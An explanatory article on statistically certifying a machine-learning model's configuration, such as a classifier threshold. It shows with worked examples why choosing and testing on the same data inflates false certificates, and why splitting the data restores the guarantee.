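# Choosing a configuration on one set of data and certifying it on another

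## What does it mean to certify a configuration?

Users of a trained machine-learning model usually still have to choose some of its settings. A spam filter scores each message, and someone has to choose the score at which it blocks a message. A language model needs a prompt and a sampling temperature, which controls how varied its answers are. These choices don't change the trained model itself, but they affect how often it goes wrong, and people normally make them by trying several values on data and keeping the best. Certification then uses labelled data and a statistical test to support a claim such as "with this setting the error rate is at most 10 per cent". The procedure has a stated limit on how often it certifies a setting for which the claim is false.

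*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which were ranges built from a sample to contain, say, 90 per cent of a population with high probability. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) turned the choice of a model's settings into a hypothesis-testing problem, and most later work builds on it. The fullest account so far is the monograph *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026).

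### Configurations, losses and risks

A configuration is one complete choice of the settings that govern how a trained model behaves. It can be a single number, like the spam filter's threshold, or several numbers. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) worked with Transformer models (the kind of network behind modern language models) that can save computation by skipping some of their internal components, dropping parts of the input text, or answering before all their layers have run. Each of these methods has its own threshold, so a configuration of these models consists of three numbers.

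The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that scores how badly a configuration does on one case. For a classifier, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Other losses can take values in between, such as the share of a model's reported findings that are false. The risk of a configuration is its expected loss on a new case from the same source. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the long-run error rate. We cannot observe the risk itself, only the average loss on a finite batch of cases, which will be above or below the risk by chance.

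Estimating the size of that luck requires an assumption about the data, usually that the cases are independent and identically distributed. This means that each case comes from the same source as the cases the model will meet in use, and no case carries information about another. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling from that source the only unverifiable assumption in his version of the theory. In his example of forecasting rain, consecutive days resemble each other, so independence is a fair approximation only for days well apart. The training data need not meet this assumption. Bates and colleagues point out that a model may have learned from an entirely different source, as long as the cases used to calibrate it match the cases it will face.

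As a running example, take a classifier that gives each case a score and attaches a label when the score passes a threshold. There are 20 candidate thresholds and 1,000 labelled cases. The user will accept an error rate of at most 10 per cent, so the risk limit α is 0.10. The user also accepts a 5 per cent chance that the procedure certifies a threshold whose true risk exceeds that limit, so the failure tolerance δ is 0.05.

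### The guarantee

Written out, the promise is

P(risk of the chosen configuration ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The 10 per cent and the 5 per cent in the example concern different kinds of chance. The 10 per cent is the user's limit on risk, which is the error rate on future cases. A threshold with a risk of 0.09 is acceptable to this user even though it will mislabel about nine in every hundred new cases, and those errors don't mean the certificate has failed. The 5 per cent concerns which 1,000 labelled cases happened to be drawn. A different batch would have given different error counts, perhaps a different chosen threshold, and so a different risk. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues note that the risk of the chosen configuration is random because the choice depends on the data, and that it is constant once the data are given.

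If a thousand teams each collected their own 1,000 cases from the same source and ran the same procedure, on average at most 50 of them would certify a threshold with a risk above 0.10. Once a team has certified a threshold, its risk is either within the limit or not, and the team cannot tell which. The 95 per cent describes the procedure, and how much confidence it should give a team in its own certificate is a separate and harder question.

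Farzaneh and Simeone stress that certifying a configuration does not mean that it is the best one or that it performs equally well across conditions. The limit applies to the average risk. For example, a threshold that errs on 30 per cent of cases in a group making up a fifth of the population, and on 5 per cent of all other cases, has a risk of exactly 0.10 and respects the limit.

A procedure should certify nothing if all 20 thresholds have a risk above 0.10, or if there is too little data to tell. Angelopoulos and colleagues have their procedure abstain in these cases, and they count abstaining as a success because it certifies nothing unsafe. The formula above uses the same convention. A procedure that always abstains therefore meets the guarantee but is useless. A useful procedure also needs power, meaning a high probability of certifying a configuration that is within the limit.

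### Starting from the assumption that the configuration is unsafe

A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the data contradict it strongly enough. In a typical clinical trial, the null is that two treatments have the same effect, and rejecting it means that the researchers have found a difference. In certification, the null is that the configuration's risk exceeds α. We reject this null, and so certify the configuration, when the observed risk is so low that it would be unlikely if the configuration were unsafe. Farzaneh and Simeone describe the null as the status quo, and give "an AI model is not reliable" as an example alongside "a new drug is not effective".

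Medicine has a similar set-up in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new product is "not unacceptably worse" than one already in use (Schumi and Wittes, 2011, *Through the looking glass*). There too, investigators hope to conclude that something bad is absent, and they must support that conclusion with data.

The direction of the test matters most when data are scarce. With the correct null hypothesis, that the risk exceeds 0.10, ten cases are too few to certify a threshold even if it gets them all right. A threshold with a risk of exactly 0.10 would do so with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and it takes 29 cases without an error to bring that probability below 0.05. If the null were instead that the risk is at most 0.10, and failing to reject it counted as passing, even a mediocre classifier would usually pass, because ten cases are seldom enough to reject a null. Failing the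 correct test does not show that a configuration is unsafe. The configuration may be safe but unlucky in its sample, or safe by too small a margin for the sample to reveal.

The test runs on a p-value, a number computed from the data that tends to be small when the data fit the null badly. What makes a p-value valid is a precise condition: whenever the null is true, then for every u between 0 and 1,

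P(p ≤ u) ≤ u.

An unsafe configuration therefore produces a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time. The rule for a single configuration is to certify it if p ≤ δ. This meets the guarantee because certifying is an error only if the risk exceeds the limit. In that case the null is true, and setting u = δ in the definition shows that the rule certifies with probability at most δ.

A p-value that comes out small less often than the definition allows is still valid. Statisticians call it conservative, and tests that use it have less power.

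### Two p-values for counting errors

Say that the user fixes one threshold in advance and finds k errors in n cases. If the true risk is r, each case is like the toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability r, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, written Bin(n, r). The exact p-value is the probability of doing this well or better with a risk sitting right at the limit:

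p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k).

The null covers every risk above α, but the formula needs only α itself because higher risks are easier to rule out. Suppose each case is assigned a random number between 0 and 1 and counts as an error when that number is below the risk r. Raising r can only add errors, so it can only make a count of k or fewer less likely. If counts this low are rare at a risk of 0.10, they are even rarer at 0.12 or 0.20.

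If the true error rate is exactly at the limit α = 0.10, the expected count in 1,000 cases is 100 errors, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The probability of 84 or fewer errors is about 0.0485, and of 85 or fewer about 0.061, so the user can certify the threshold with at most 84 errors. With 500 cases the expected count is 50. The probability of 38 or fewer errors is about 0.039, and of 39 or fewer about 0.055, so the maximum is 38. The observed error rate can therefore be at most 8.4 per cent with 1,000 cases and 7.6 per cent with 500, which means the smaller sample needs a wider margin below the 10 per cent limit.

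The second p-value comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the average loss falls short of the risk by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Putting the shortfall from the limit, α − k/n, in place of t gives

p = exp(−2n(α − k/n)²) when k/n is below α, and p = 1 otherwise.

The p-value is valid for much the same reason as before. It is small only when the average loss is well below α. If the risk exceeds α, the average loss must then be even further below the risk, and the inequality bounds the probability of such a gap.

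One can do this sum on a pocket calculator, but it is far stricter. Langford derives the simple formula from the binomial one, and his derivation shows where the slack comes in. The first loss occurs on replacing the exact tail probability with an exponential bound. A count K is at most k exactly when exp(−λK) is at least exp(−λk), for any positive λ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Choosing the best λ gives the Chernoff bound, which for a fraction q = k/n below α is exp(−n·h), where

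h = q·ln(q/α) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − α)).

Hoeffding proved the same bound for losses that take any value between 0 and 1. Replacing h with the smaller and simpler 2(α − q)² loosens the bound a second time.

| p-value | Most errors allowed in 1,000 | Most errors allowed in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 84 | 38 |
| Exponential bound with h | 77 | 34 |
| Simple Hoeffding | 61 | 22 |

Most of the gap comes from the second step, which ignores how variance depends on the error rate. A coin toss varies most when the coin is fair, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Hoeffding's simple formula in effect allows for that much variation whatever the error rate. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the true standard deviation is only 0.3. The mismatch grows as errors become rarer, which is a problem because most users want low error rates. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 cases, the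 two approaches are fairly close. Hoeffding's formula gives a 90 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate of 0.26 to 0.50, and the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47. But with no errors in 1,000 cases, the exact calculation gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.3 per cent, while Hoeffding's formula gives about 3.9 per cent.

In the running example, a safe threshold with a true risk of 0.08 passes the exact test about 70 per cent of the time, but because of this caution it passes the simple Hoeffding test only about 1 per cent of the time. Bates and colleagues write that when every loss is 0 or 1, the exact binomial result "should always be used". Hoeffding's inequality is useful for losses that take values in between, where the binomial formula does not apply directly. Even there, Bates and colleagues offer the simple version only as an illustration and recommend sharper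 bounds. The hybrid in *Learn then Test*, for instance, takes the smaller of the exponential bound with h and a binomial tail multiplied by e (about 2.72). On 1,000 cases scored as right or wrong, it would allow 80 errors, close to the 84 allowed by the exact test.

These cut-offs apply only to a threshold that the user fixed before looking at the 1,000 cases. Langford describes the test as a game in which a learner must convince a verifier, and the one rule is that the learner commits to a classifier without knowing the test examples. The coin-toss argument depends on that rule. A user breaks it by counting the errors of all 20 thresholds on the 1,000 cases and then comparing the lowest count with 84.

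## Why does a p-value fail when the same data chose the configuration?

Suppose the user does this and finds that threshold 7 made the fewest errors, 81. The exact binomial p-value for 81 errors in 1,000 cases is about 0.023, below the failure tolerance of 0.05, so threshold 7 appears to qualify for certification. The arithmetic is correct, but the p-value means that an unsafe threshold would make 81 or fewer errors in at most 2.3 per cent of batches, which is true only if the user chose the threshold before seeing the data.

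### The step that breaks

The definition of validity applies to the p-value p_k of a configuration k fixed before the data arrive. The user certifies k̂, the configuration with the fewest errors, which changes from one batch to the next. The p-value of k̂ is therefore a different random quantity from any single p_k, and the definition does not cover it.

Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, wrote out the faulty step for a related problem, in which a researcher picks a test statistic and runs the test on the same sample. Translated to certification, with K configurations that are all unsafe, their formula is

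P(certify) = Σ P(p_k ≤ δ | k̂ = k) · P(k̂ = k),

where the sum runs over the K configurations and the bar means "given that". The probabilities P(k̂ = k) add up to 1, so the total would be at most δ if every conditional probability were at most δ. But validity limits only P(p_k ≤ δ), the probability over all batches. The naive user puts this in place of the probability over just those batches in which k won, and in those batches k had an unusually low count. Had the user chosen k̂ on separate, independent cases, the condition would carry no information about the testing errors and the substitution would be harmless.

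### The smallest of 20 p-values

All 20 thresholds are tested on the same number of cases, so the one with the fewest errors also has the smallest p-value. The user gets a certificate exactly when the smallest of the 20 p-values is at most δ.

The probability of that is easy to find if the p-values are independent and uniform, meaning that each falls at or below u with probability exactly u. The smallest p-value exceeds u only if all K of them do. Each does so with probability 1 − u, and independence lets us multiply, so

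P(smallest ≤ u) = 1 − (1 − u)^K.

With K = 20 and u = 0.05, this probability is 0.64. The exact binomial test gives a slightly lower figure because error counts are whole numbers. If all 20 thresholds have a risk just above 0.10 and their errors are independent, each has a probability of about 0.0485 of making 84 errors or fewer on the 1,000 cases and so passing. A user who picks the best threshold on those cases and certifies it on the same cases then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9515²⁰, or about 0.63, although every threshold's risk is above the 0.10 limit and the tolerance for false certification was 0.05. The figure is the same for a user who tests all 20 and keeps any that pass.

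Threshold 7 on its own behaves as the theory requires, passing the test in 4.85 per cent of batches. If the user breaks ties at random, then by symmetry it also wins, meaning it has the lowest count, in 5 per cent of batches. It both wins and passes in about 3.15 per cent, so it passes in 3.15 out of 5, or about 63 per cent, of the batches it wins. This is the conditional probability in the formula from Kübler and colleagues, and it is the only one that matters to a user who looks at threshold 7 only when it wins.

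Without independence there is still a ceiling. The smallest p-value is at most u only if at least one of the K is, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

P(smallest ≤ u) ≤ Ku.

This ceiling requires only that each p-value is valid. The probability of at least one false claim reaches it only if no two of the p-values can be small in the same batch. Farzaneh and Simeone give an example of 50 tests at a level of 0.01, where that probability is 39.5 per cent under independence and the ceiling is 50 per cent. Only unsafe configurations add to the sum, because certifying a safe one is not an error. But the user doesn't know how many of the 20 are unsafe, so has to allow for all of them.

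### Candidates that share their errors

The errors of 20 thresholds on one score are far from independent. Two neighbouring thresholds treat every case alike except those whose scores fall between them. If three cases fall there, the two error counts can differ by at most three, so choosing the better threshold can lower the error count by luck only very slightly.

How much the overlap helps depends on how often the candidates disagree. The table covers the same 20 candidates, each with a risk just above 0.10, under the assumption that errors are equally correlated across all pairs. The probabilities come from a normal approximation to the error counts.

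| Cases in 1,000 on which exactly one of a pair errs | Correlation of their errors | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 63% |
| 90 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 18 | 0.9 | 13% |
| about 2 | 0.99 | 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% |

When the candidates are identical, the p-value remains valid despite the choice. But the error rate rises quickly once they differ. Even when candidates disagree on fewer than 2 per cent of cases, reusing the data pushes the chance of a false certificate to more than twice the tolerance. Twenty closely spaced thresholds may raise the error rate only a little, while twenty different prompts for a language model, each failing on its own set of questions, could bring it much closer to the rate in the top row.

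### The winner's measured risk is too low

The same failure biases the winner's measured risk downward. The lowest of K measured risks is never higher than the measured risk of any particular configuration, so its expected value cannot exceed the lowest true risk among the K. The winner's true risk cannot be lower than that. On average, therefore, the winner's measured risk is no higher than its true risk, however the candidates are correlated, and it is strictly lower whenever chance affects which candidate wins.

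In the running example with independent errors, the winner makes about 83 errors on average, a measured rate of 8.3 per cent against a true rate of 10 per cent. The cut-off for a certificate is 84 errors, so a winner with only the usual luck passes.

A larger search makes this worse. The best of 100 such candidates has an observed error rate of about 7.7 per cent on average and passes more than 99 per cent of the time. The best of 1,000 averages about 7.1 per cent. The size of the search is the number of configurations the user compared, even if only the last one got a formal test. Repeated use of a public benchmark amounts to the same kind of search spread over many teams.

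A short argument limits the average size of the bias. Let D_k be the true risk of configuration k minus its measured risk on n cases. For losses between 0 and 1, a lemma of Hoeffding's says that exp(sD_k) has a mean of at most exp(s²/8n) for any positive s. The exponential of s times the largest D_k is at most the sum of all K exponentials, so its mean is at most K·exp(s²/8n). Taking logarithms (Jensen's inequality allows this) shows that the largest D_k has a mean of at most

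ln(K)/s + s/(8n).

The best choice of s is √(8n·ln K), which gives

average bias of the winner ≤ √(ln K / 2n).

For 20 candidates and 1,000 cases, the bound is 3.9 percentage points. The actual bias in the example is about 1.7 points, and most of the gap comes from the same overestimate of variance that weakens Hoeffding's simple p-value. The formula is more useful for showing how the bound changes with the number of candidates and cases. The bound is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it doubles only when the search grows from 20 candidates to 160,000. Using four times as many cases halves it.

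A larger data set does not solve the problem. With 10,000 cases, the winner of the 20 thresholds shows an error rate of about 9.4 per cent, much closer to the true rate. But the test's cut-off also loosens, from 84 errors in 1,000 cases to 950 in 10,000, and the winner averages about 944. The chance of a false certificate is still 63 per cent, because the formula for the smallest p-value contains K and u but not n, the number of cases.

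More data do limit how bad a wrongly certified configuration is likely to be. If all 20 thresholds have a true risk of 10.5 per cent, the probability of a false certificate is about 26 per cent with 1,000 cases and about 1 per cent with 10,000. That may be good enough in practice for a user who would accept a risk of 10.5 per cent, but the guarantee has to hold for every configuration whose risk is above the limit, even slightly.

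### Why the problem can stay hidden

In *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of statistical methods for questions that the data suggested, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) measured the effect in a simulation. They gave 100 candidates one measurement each, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The true value was 0 for 99 of the candidates and 0, 3.5 or 7 for the remaining one, depending on the setting. They simulated 2,000 data sets at each of the three settings. In each data set, they picked the candidate with the highest measurement and computed the textbook 90 per cent confidence interval for its true value. For a candidate fixed in advance, such an interval contains the true value in 90 per cent of data sets.

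When every candidate's true value was 0, the intervals contained it in 17 of 2,000 data sets, or 0.85 per cent. The formula for the smallest p-value gives nearly the same figure. The interval extends 1.645 either side of the highest measurement, so it misses 0 whenever that measurement is above 1.645. A single candidate's measurement exceeds 1.645 with probability 0.05, and all 100 stay below it with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

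Coverage rose to 77.9 per cent when the one good candidate had a true value of 3.5, and to 88.8 per cent, close to the textbook figure, when the true value was 7. At 7, the good candidate is so far above the noise that it wins almost every time. The choice then hardly depends on the data, and the analysis is almost the same as if the researcher had named that candidate in advance.

Average coverage can hide how badly the interval performs when a wrong candidate wins. In a companion simulation with a true value of 4, Neufeld and colleagues separated the data sets by whether the right candidate had won. Coverage was 85.2 per cent overall, 93.6 per cent when the right candidate won, and zero when a wrong one did. On these figures, a wrong candidate won in roughly 9 per cent of data sets.

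In certification too, the winner's score doesn't show whether reusing the data is safe. Suppose one threshold has a true risk of 6 per cent and the other 19 have risks just above 10 per cent, again with independent errors. The good threshold then has the lowest error count in about 99 batches out of 100. Reusing the data leads to a false certificate about 1 per cent of the time, well within the tolerance, and a team that always worked with candidates like these would have no reason to suspect its method. But a measured error rate of 7 per cent could come from a good threshold with slightly bad luck or from the luckiest of a thousand poor ones, and the team can't tell which.

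This can also happen without an explicit list of candidates, when an algorithm does the searching and the analyst sees only the result. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a regression tree, which searches for the split of the data that best separates high outcomes from low ones, and a clustering algorithm, which sorts observations into groups. When there was no real structure to find, nominal 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 36 per cent of the time for the region the tree selected and about 37 per cent of the time for the difference between the groups.

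### Tuning with and without a certificate

Farzaneh and Simeone compared ordinary tuning with certified tuning on an information-bottleneck model, which compresses its input into a short representation meant to keep the information relevant to a target. One setting controls the balance between the two goals. They required the representation to share at least 2.28 units of information with the target, and allowed a 10 per cent chance of falling short. Over 100 draws of the calibration data, ordinary tuning chose a setting that fell short about 27 per cent of the time. Certified tuning first screened the settings with a statistical test, then chose the one that compressed most among those that passed. Its choice fell short about 7 per cent of the time.

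They found wider gaps in two experiments with a tolerance of 20 per cent. When classifying images of clothing, ordinary tuning missed its requirement in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent for certified tuning. For a wireless network with 256 candidate schedulers and a limit on the average packet delay, ordinary tuning missed in 66 per cent of runs and certified tuning never did. Farzaneh and Simeone attribute the misses in the image experiment to selection bias, because ordinary tuning favours a configuration whose measured risk happens to be lower than its true risk.

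Reusing the data probably explains much of the difference, but these comparisons don't isolate its effect. Ordinary tuning takes the best-looking setting and leaves no margin for chance. If a favourable estimate were enough for acceptance, even a single setting fixed in advance would often pass when its true performance fell slightly short of the requirement. The certified method both allows for the search and demands a margin, so the gap between 27 and 7 per cent reflects both differences. A hundred trials are also too few to establish that the true miss rate behind the observed 7 per cent is below 10 per cent, so that claim has to rely on the proof. The experiments do show that ordinary tuning can miss requirements far more often than a user with a 10 or 20 per cent tolerance would accept.

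### An old warning

Statisticians have long known about this problem. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, listed it among the unsolved difficulties of testing economic models. He wrote that if the data used to estimate a model's parameters also influenced the choice of model, the calculated sampling variances no longer directly reflect how reliable the estimates are. In another article that year, quoted by Neufeld and colleagues, he admitted that economists "constantly take hints from the data" about which hypotheses to test on those same data.

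More than four decades later, Leo Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, called a common version of the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". In regression with many candidate variables, analysts let a program pick the variables that fit best and then judged the result by formulas that assume the variables were chosen beforehand. Breiman showed that the derivation of one such formula, Mallows's Cp, holds only if the choice of variables does not depend on the data.

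In an example from Mallows, who noticed the problem in 1973, none of the candidate variables has any real effect, and the analyst keeps the set with the best Cp. With 40 variables and a noise variance of 1, the analyst keeps about six on average. The resulting model's squared error, summed over the data points, averages about 23, but the Cp estimate of it averages about −10, even though a squared error can't be negative.

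The name that stuck for this mistake, "double dipping", comes from neuroscience. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) described it as using one data set both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a 2019 guide for authors and reviewers, gives the example of researchers who find that a treatment has no overall effect on how fast a population of neurons fires. They then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones have become more active. Some neurons were in the quiet group only because their first measurement happened to be low, and their second would tend to be higher even without the treatment.

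The same problem arises in brain imaging when researchers find the region that responds most strongly to a task and then test its response on the same data. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, has four conditions, A to D, with no true difference between A and B. Selecting the region by comparing A with D, then testing it on the same data, produced a significant difference between A and B (p < 0.01). Selecting the region with independent data removed the distortion.

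## Why does testing on separate data restore the guarantee?

Suppose the user had instead split the 1,000 cases at random into two halves before counting any errors. The user counts the errors of all 20 thresholds on the first 500 cases, the optimisation data, and picks the threshold with the fewest. The user then tests only that threshold on the other 500 cases, the testing data, and certifies it if it makes at most 38 errors.

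If all 20 thresholds have a risk just above 0.10, this user gets a false certificate about 3.9 per cent of the time. The user who chose and tested on the same 1,000 cases got one 63 per cent of the time when the thresholds' errors were independent. The 3.9 per cent is the probability that one unsafe threshold makes 38 or fewer errors in 500 cases, so it would be the same if the user had tried 20,000 thresholds.

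### The proof

Let D_opt be the optimisation data, D_test the testing data, and k̂ the configuration the user picks. Let p_k be the p-value of configuration k on the testing data. As before, the user certifies k̂ if its p-value is at most δ.

Start by holding the optimisation data fixed at one particular batch, d. The choice depends on nothing else, so k̂ is now one definite configuration, k, and is no longer random. (If the search itself uses random numbers, we can count them as part of D_opt.)

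The testing data are independent of the optimisation data, so fixing D_opt at d leaves their distribution unchanged. Hence

P(p_k̂ ≤ δ | D_opt = d) = P(p_k ≤ δ).

The right-hand side concerns a configuration fixed before the testing data arrive, so the guarantee for a single configuration applies. If k is unsafe, this probability is at most δ, and if k is safe, no certificate for it can be false. Either way,

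P(false certificate | D_opt = d) ≤ δ.

This holds for every possible batch d. The overall probability of a false certificate is the average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each batch is, and an average of numbers that are all at most δ is itself at most δ:

P(false certificate) = E[P(false certificate | D_opt)] ≤ δ.

After a split, threshold k is as likely to pass given that it won as it is in general. This step fails in the naive argument. If 20 unsafe thresholds each have a risk of 0.10 and make independent errors, the one with the fewest errors in the first 500 cases averages about 38 there because of luck. In the second 500 it averages 50, like any other threshold with that risk.

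### A guarantee for every choice

The bound for a fixed batch is stronger than the final one because it keeps the false-certificate rate at or below δ among the batches that led the user to threshold 7, and also among those that led to threshold 12. Neufeld and colleagues argue that analysts should want this kind of guarantee. In their simulation with one good candidate, they also tried wider intervals that allow for picking the best of all the candidates. These 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 98.3 per cent of the time overall, but only 81.1 per cent of the time when a wrong candidate had been picked. An analyst who had picked a poor candidate was therefore more likely to be misled about how good it was. Neufeld and colleagues accept that some readers will care only about the overall rate, which splitting also controls.

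The guarantee does not limit the share of certificates that are false. If a search finds only unsafe thresholds, about 4 per cent of its users will still get a certificate, and all of those certificates will be false.

Splitting also requires both halves to contain information about every candidate. Neufeld and colleagues point out that splitting can't work in their example of picking a winner, where each candidate has a single measurement. An analyst who picks candidate 4 because of its measurement has no second measurement to test it with. Certification usually avoids this problem because the user can run any configuration on any labelled case.

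### What the proof does not depend on

The proof doesn't depend on how the user chose k̂. Farzaneh and Simeone accept candidates from any tuning method, including grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the user can even choose through an improvised exploration of the data, whereas methods that test on the same data and correct for the choice require a formal description of how the user made it.

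The proof does not depend on the number of configurations either. The best of a million unsafe thresholds with independent errors would make only about 20 errors in the first 500 cases, an apparent error rate of 4 per cent. On the second 500 cases, it would still average 50 errors and pass about 3.9 per cent of the time.

The optimisation data, like the training data, don't have to come from the same source as future cases. A user could search for a configuration using synthetic data or records from another hospital, though the one chosen might be worse. The exact binomial test also makes no assumption about how scores or labels are distributed.

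Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, applied the same reasoning to synthetic controls, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy on a single region. They compare the region with a weighted mix of others, choosing the weights so that the mix tracks the region before the policy began. In Spruk's simulations, intervals that used the same periods to fit the weights and to estimate the noise contained the true effect 82 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 95. Spruk fits the weights on early periods and measures the error on later ones. The resulting guarantee covers any fitting rule that uses only the early periods, but it also requires an assumption about how far the region can drift from its comparison.

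A bad search therefore leaves the user with fewer certificates, but it doesn't raise the false-certificate rate above δ. This loss of power can be serious. *SNPL* (2025), on choosing safe policy changes from data, warns that when there are many candidates and the differences between them are hard to detect, the policy that looks safe on the learning half often fails on the testing half.

Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026), in *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, asked whether a learned rule should replace a laboratory's fixed plan for deciding which chemical compounds to image again. They developed the rule on 13,748 compounds, froze it, and applied it to 11,265 others. The rule selected 595 compounds, and they counted the extra imaging as unnecessary for 206 of them, or 34.6 per cent. This was just below their limit of 35 per cent, but the 95 per cent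 upper bound was 38.0 per cent, so the rule failed the test and they kept the fixed plan. If we treat the 595 compounds as independent cases, the exact binomial p-value is about 0.44, meaning that a rule with a true rate of 35 per cent would do at least this well about 44 per cent of the time.

### What the user must fix first

The proof treats everything except the testing data as constant, so the user has to settle everything else before looking at them. The most precise statement of this condition comes from Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*. They certify models that answer some inputs and abstain on others, and they divide the data into three parts:

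- The training part produces the predictor and the score that decides when it answers.
- The tuning part determines the candidate thresholds and the user's own parameters, including α and δ. It can also help to build the score.
- The certification part is for the certifying algorithm alone, which uses it once.

Their proof relies on a property they call "cert-independent", which means that the predictor, the score, the candidates and the parameters can depend in any way on the training data, the tuning data and outside randomness, but not on the certification data. The proof then conditions on the training and tuning data, which together play the role of D_opt, and averages over them at the end, as above.

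Under this definition, the user can decide that 10 per cent is a realistic limit after looking at the tuning data, but not after looking at the certification data. Yu and Liu choose their final thresholds on the certification data, but their test accounts for all the candidates at once, and the list of candidates does not depend on that data.

For the simpler procedure, the user has to fix the following before touching the testing data:

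- the trained model, and the configuration to test (or a shortlist and the order of testing, if there are several)
- the loss, including what counts as an error and what happens to cases with missing or disputed labels
- the risk limit α and the failure tolerance δ
- the test itself, meaning the formula for the p-value and the number of testing cases.

Users may be tempted to change the loss after the test because they can often find a plausible reason to excuse an error. A threshold that fails with 41 errors passes if the user decides that three of them were labelling mistakes, and few users would search as hard for labelling mistakes that had counted in the threshold's favour. Bi and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by deciding beforehand to count missing outcomes in the way least favourable to their rule.

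Suppose instead that the threshold makes 39 errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.055, and the user raises δ to 0.06. A user who would do this was allowing up to 39 errors from the start, so the chance of a false certificate was about 5.5 per cent. If the user is willing to raise δ as far as necessary, that chance has no limit. Running two tests and reporting the more favourable one also raises the chance of a false certificate, as does adding testing cases until the threshold passes.

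The risk limit is a partial exception. For a single configuration, the user can invert the exact test and report the smallest α at which the configuration would have passed. This is a valid 95 per cent upper limit on the risk, even though the user didn't name it beforehand. With 42 errors in 500 cases, it is about 10.7 per cent. The user can report that figure, but it doesn't certify the threshold at 10 per cent.

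### Using p-values to rank

The user can also compute p-values on the optimisation data, as long as they serve only to choose or order candidates. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues do this in their Pareto testing procedure. They want each configuration to respect limits on several risks, such as the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst-affected class. For each configuration, they compute a p-value for each risk on the optimisation data, which puts different kinds of risk on a common scale. They take the largest of these p-values, because the configuration must respect every limit. They then order the configurations by this value, smallest first, and compute new p-values on the testing data to decide which ones to certify.

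The first set of p-values is too small for the configurations that came out on top, for the same reasons the naive certificate failed. But the proof doesn't require the ranking to be correct. It would hold even if the user ranked the candidates at random, though a good ranking makes the first test more likely to succeed.

Suppose threshold 7 makes 34 errors in the first 500 cases and 47 in the second 500. Its optimisation p-value is about 0.008 and its testing p-value is about 0.36. The optimisation p-value is a good reason to test threshold 7 before the others, but certification depends on the testing p-value, which is too high to certify it. Across both halves, threshold 7 made 81 errors in 1,000 cases, the same total that gave a p-value of 0.023 when the user chose and tested on all the data.

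Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also tried certifying a configuration with the same p-values they had used to search for it. From a grid of 6,480 configurations of a language model, they picked the one that needed the least computation among those whose p-values met the tolerance, without correcting for the search. Across 100 random splits of data from a question-answering task, the chosen configuration exceeded the risk limit in more than the permitted 10 per cent of splits. The methods with a valid guarantee, including Pareto testing, stayed within that 10 per cent.

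### Where the design came from

The statistician David Cox analysed data splitting in a 1975 paper, and two years later he described it as well known. Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, sets out Cox's example. An analyst has a sample from each of several populations, at most one of which has a mean above zero. The analyst divides every sample in two, finds the population with the largest mean in the first parts, and tests that population on its second part alone. Cox found this fairly efficient, but he objected that if the split is random, two people who analyse the same data by the same method can get different answers.

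Vovk simulated Cox's example, splitting each data set 100 times. When the true effect was moderate, whether the result was significant depended heavily on the split. A user therefore has to fix the split beforehand, because trying several and keeping one that gives a certificate would again be a choice based on the testing data.

Machine-learning researchers have used the same design to put error margins around predictions. In split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues described for regression in 2002, the user fits a model on one part of the data and measures the size of its errors on the other part, the calibration cases. With 99 calibration cases, a fixed model and no ties, the error on a new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the errors, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 with probability 0.90. Adding and subtracting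 that 90th error from the prediction gives an interval that contains the new value 90 per cent of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces wide intervals. This 90 per cent averages over both the calibration cases and the new case, whereas certification treats the two kinds of chance separately, with δ for the calibration cases and α for the new case.

The closest forerunners of certified tuning are the Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed them as a way for users to limit harmful behaviour without being experts in statistics, and published the idea in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably. An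 algorithm a, given data D, must then satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

If g is the risk minus α, this is the certification guarantee.

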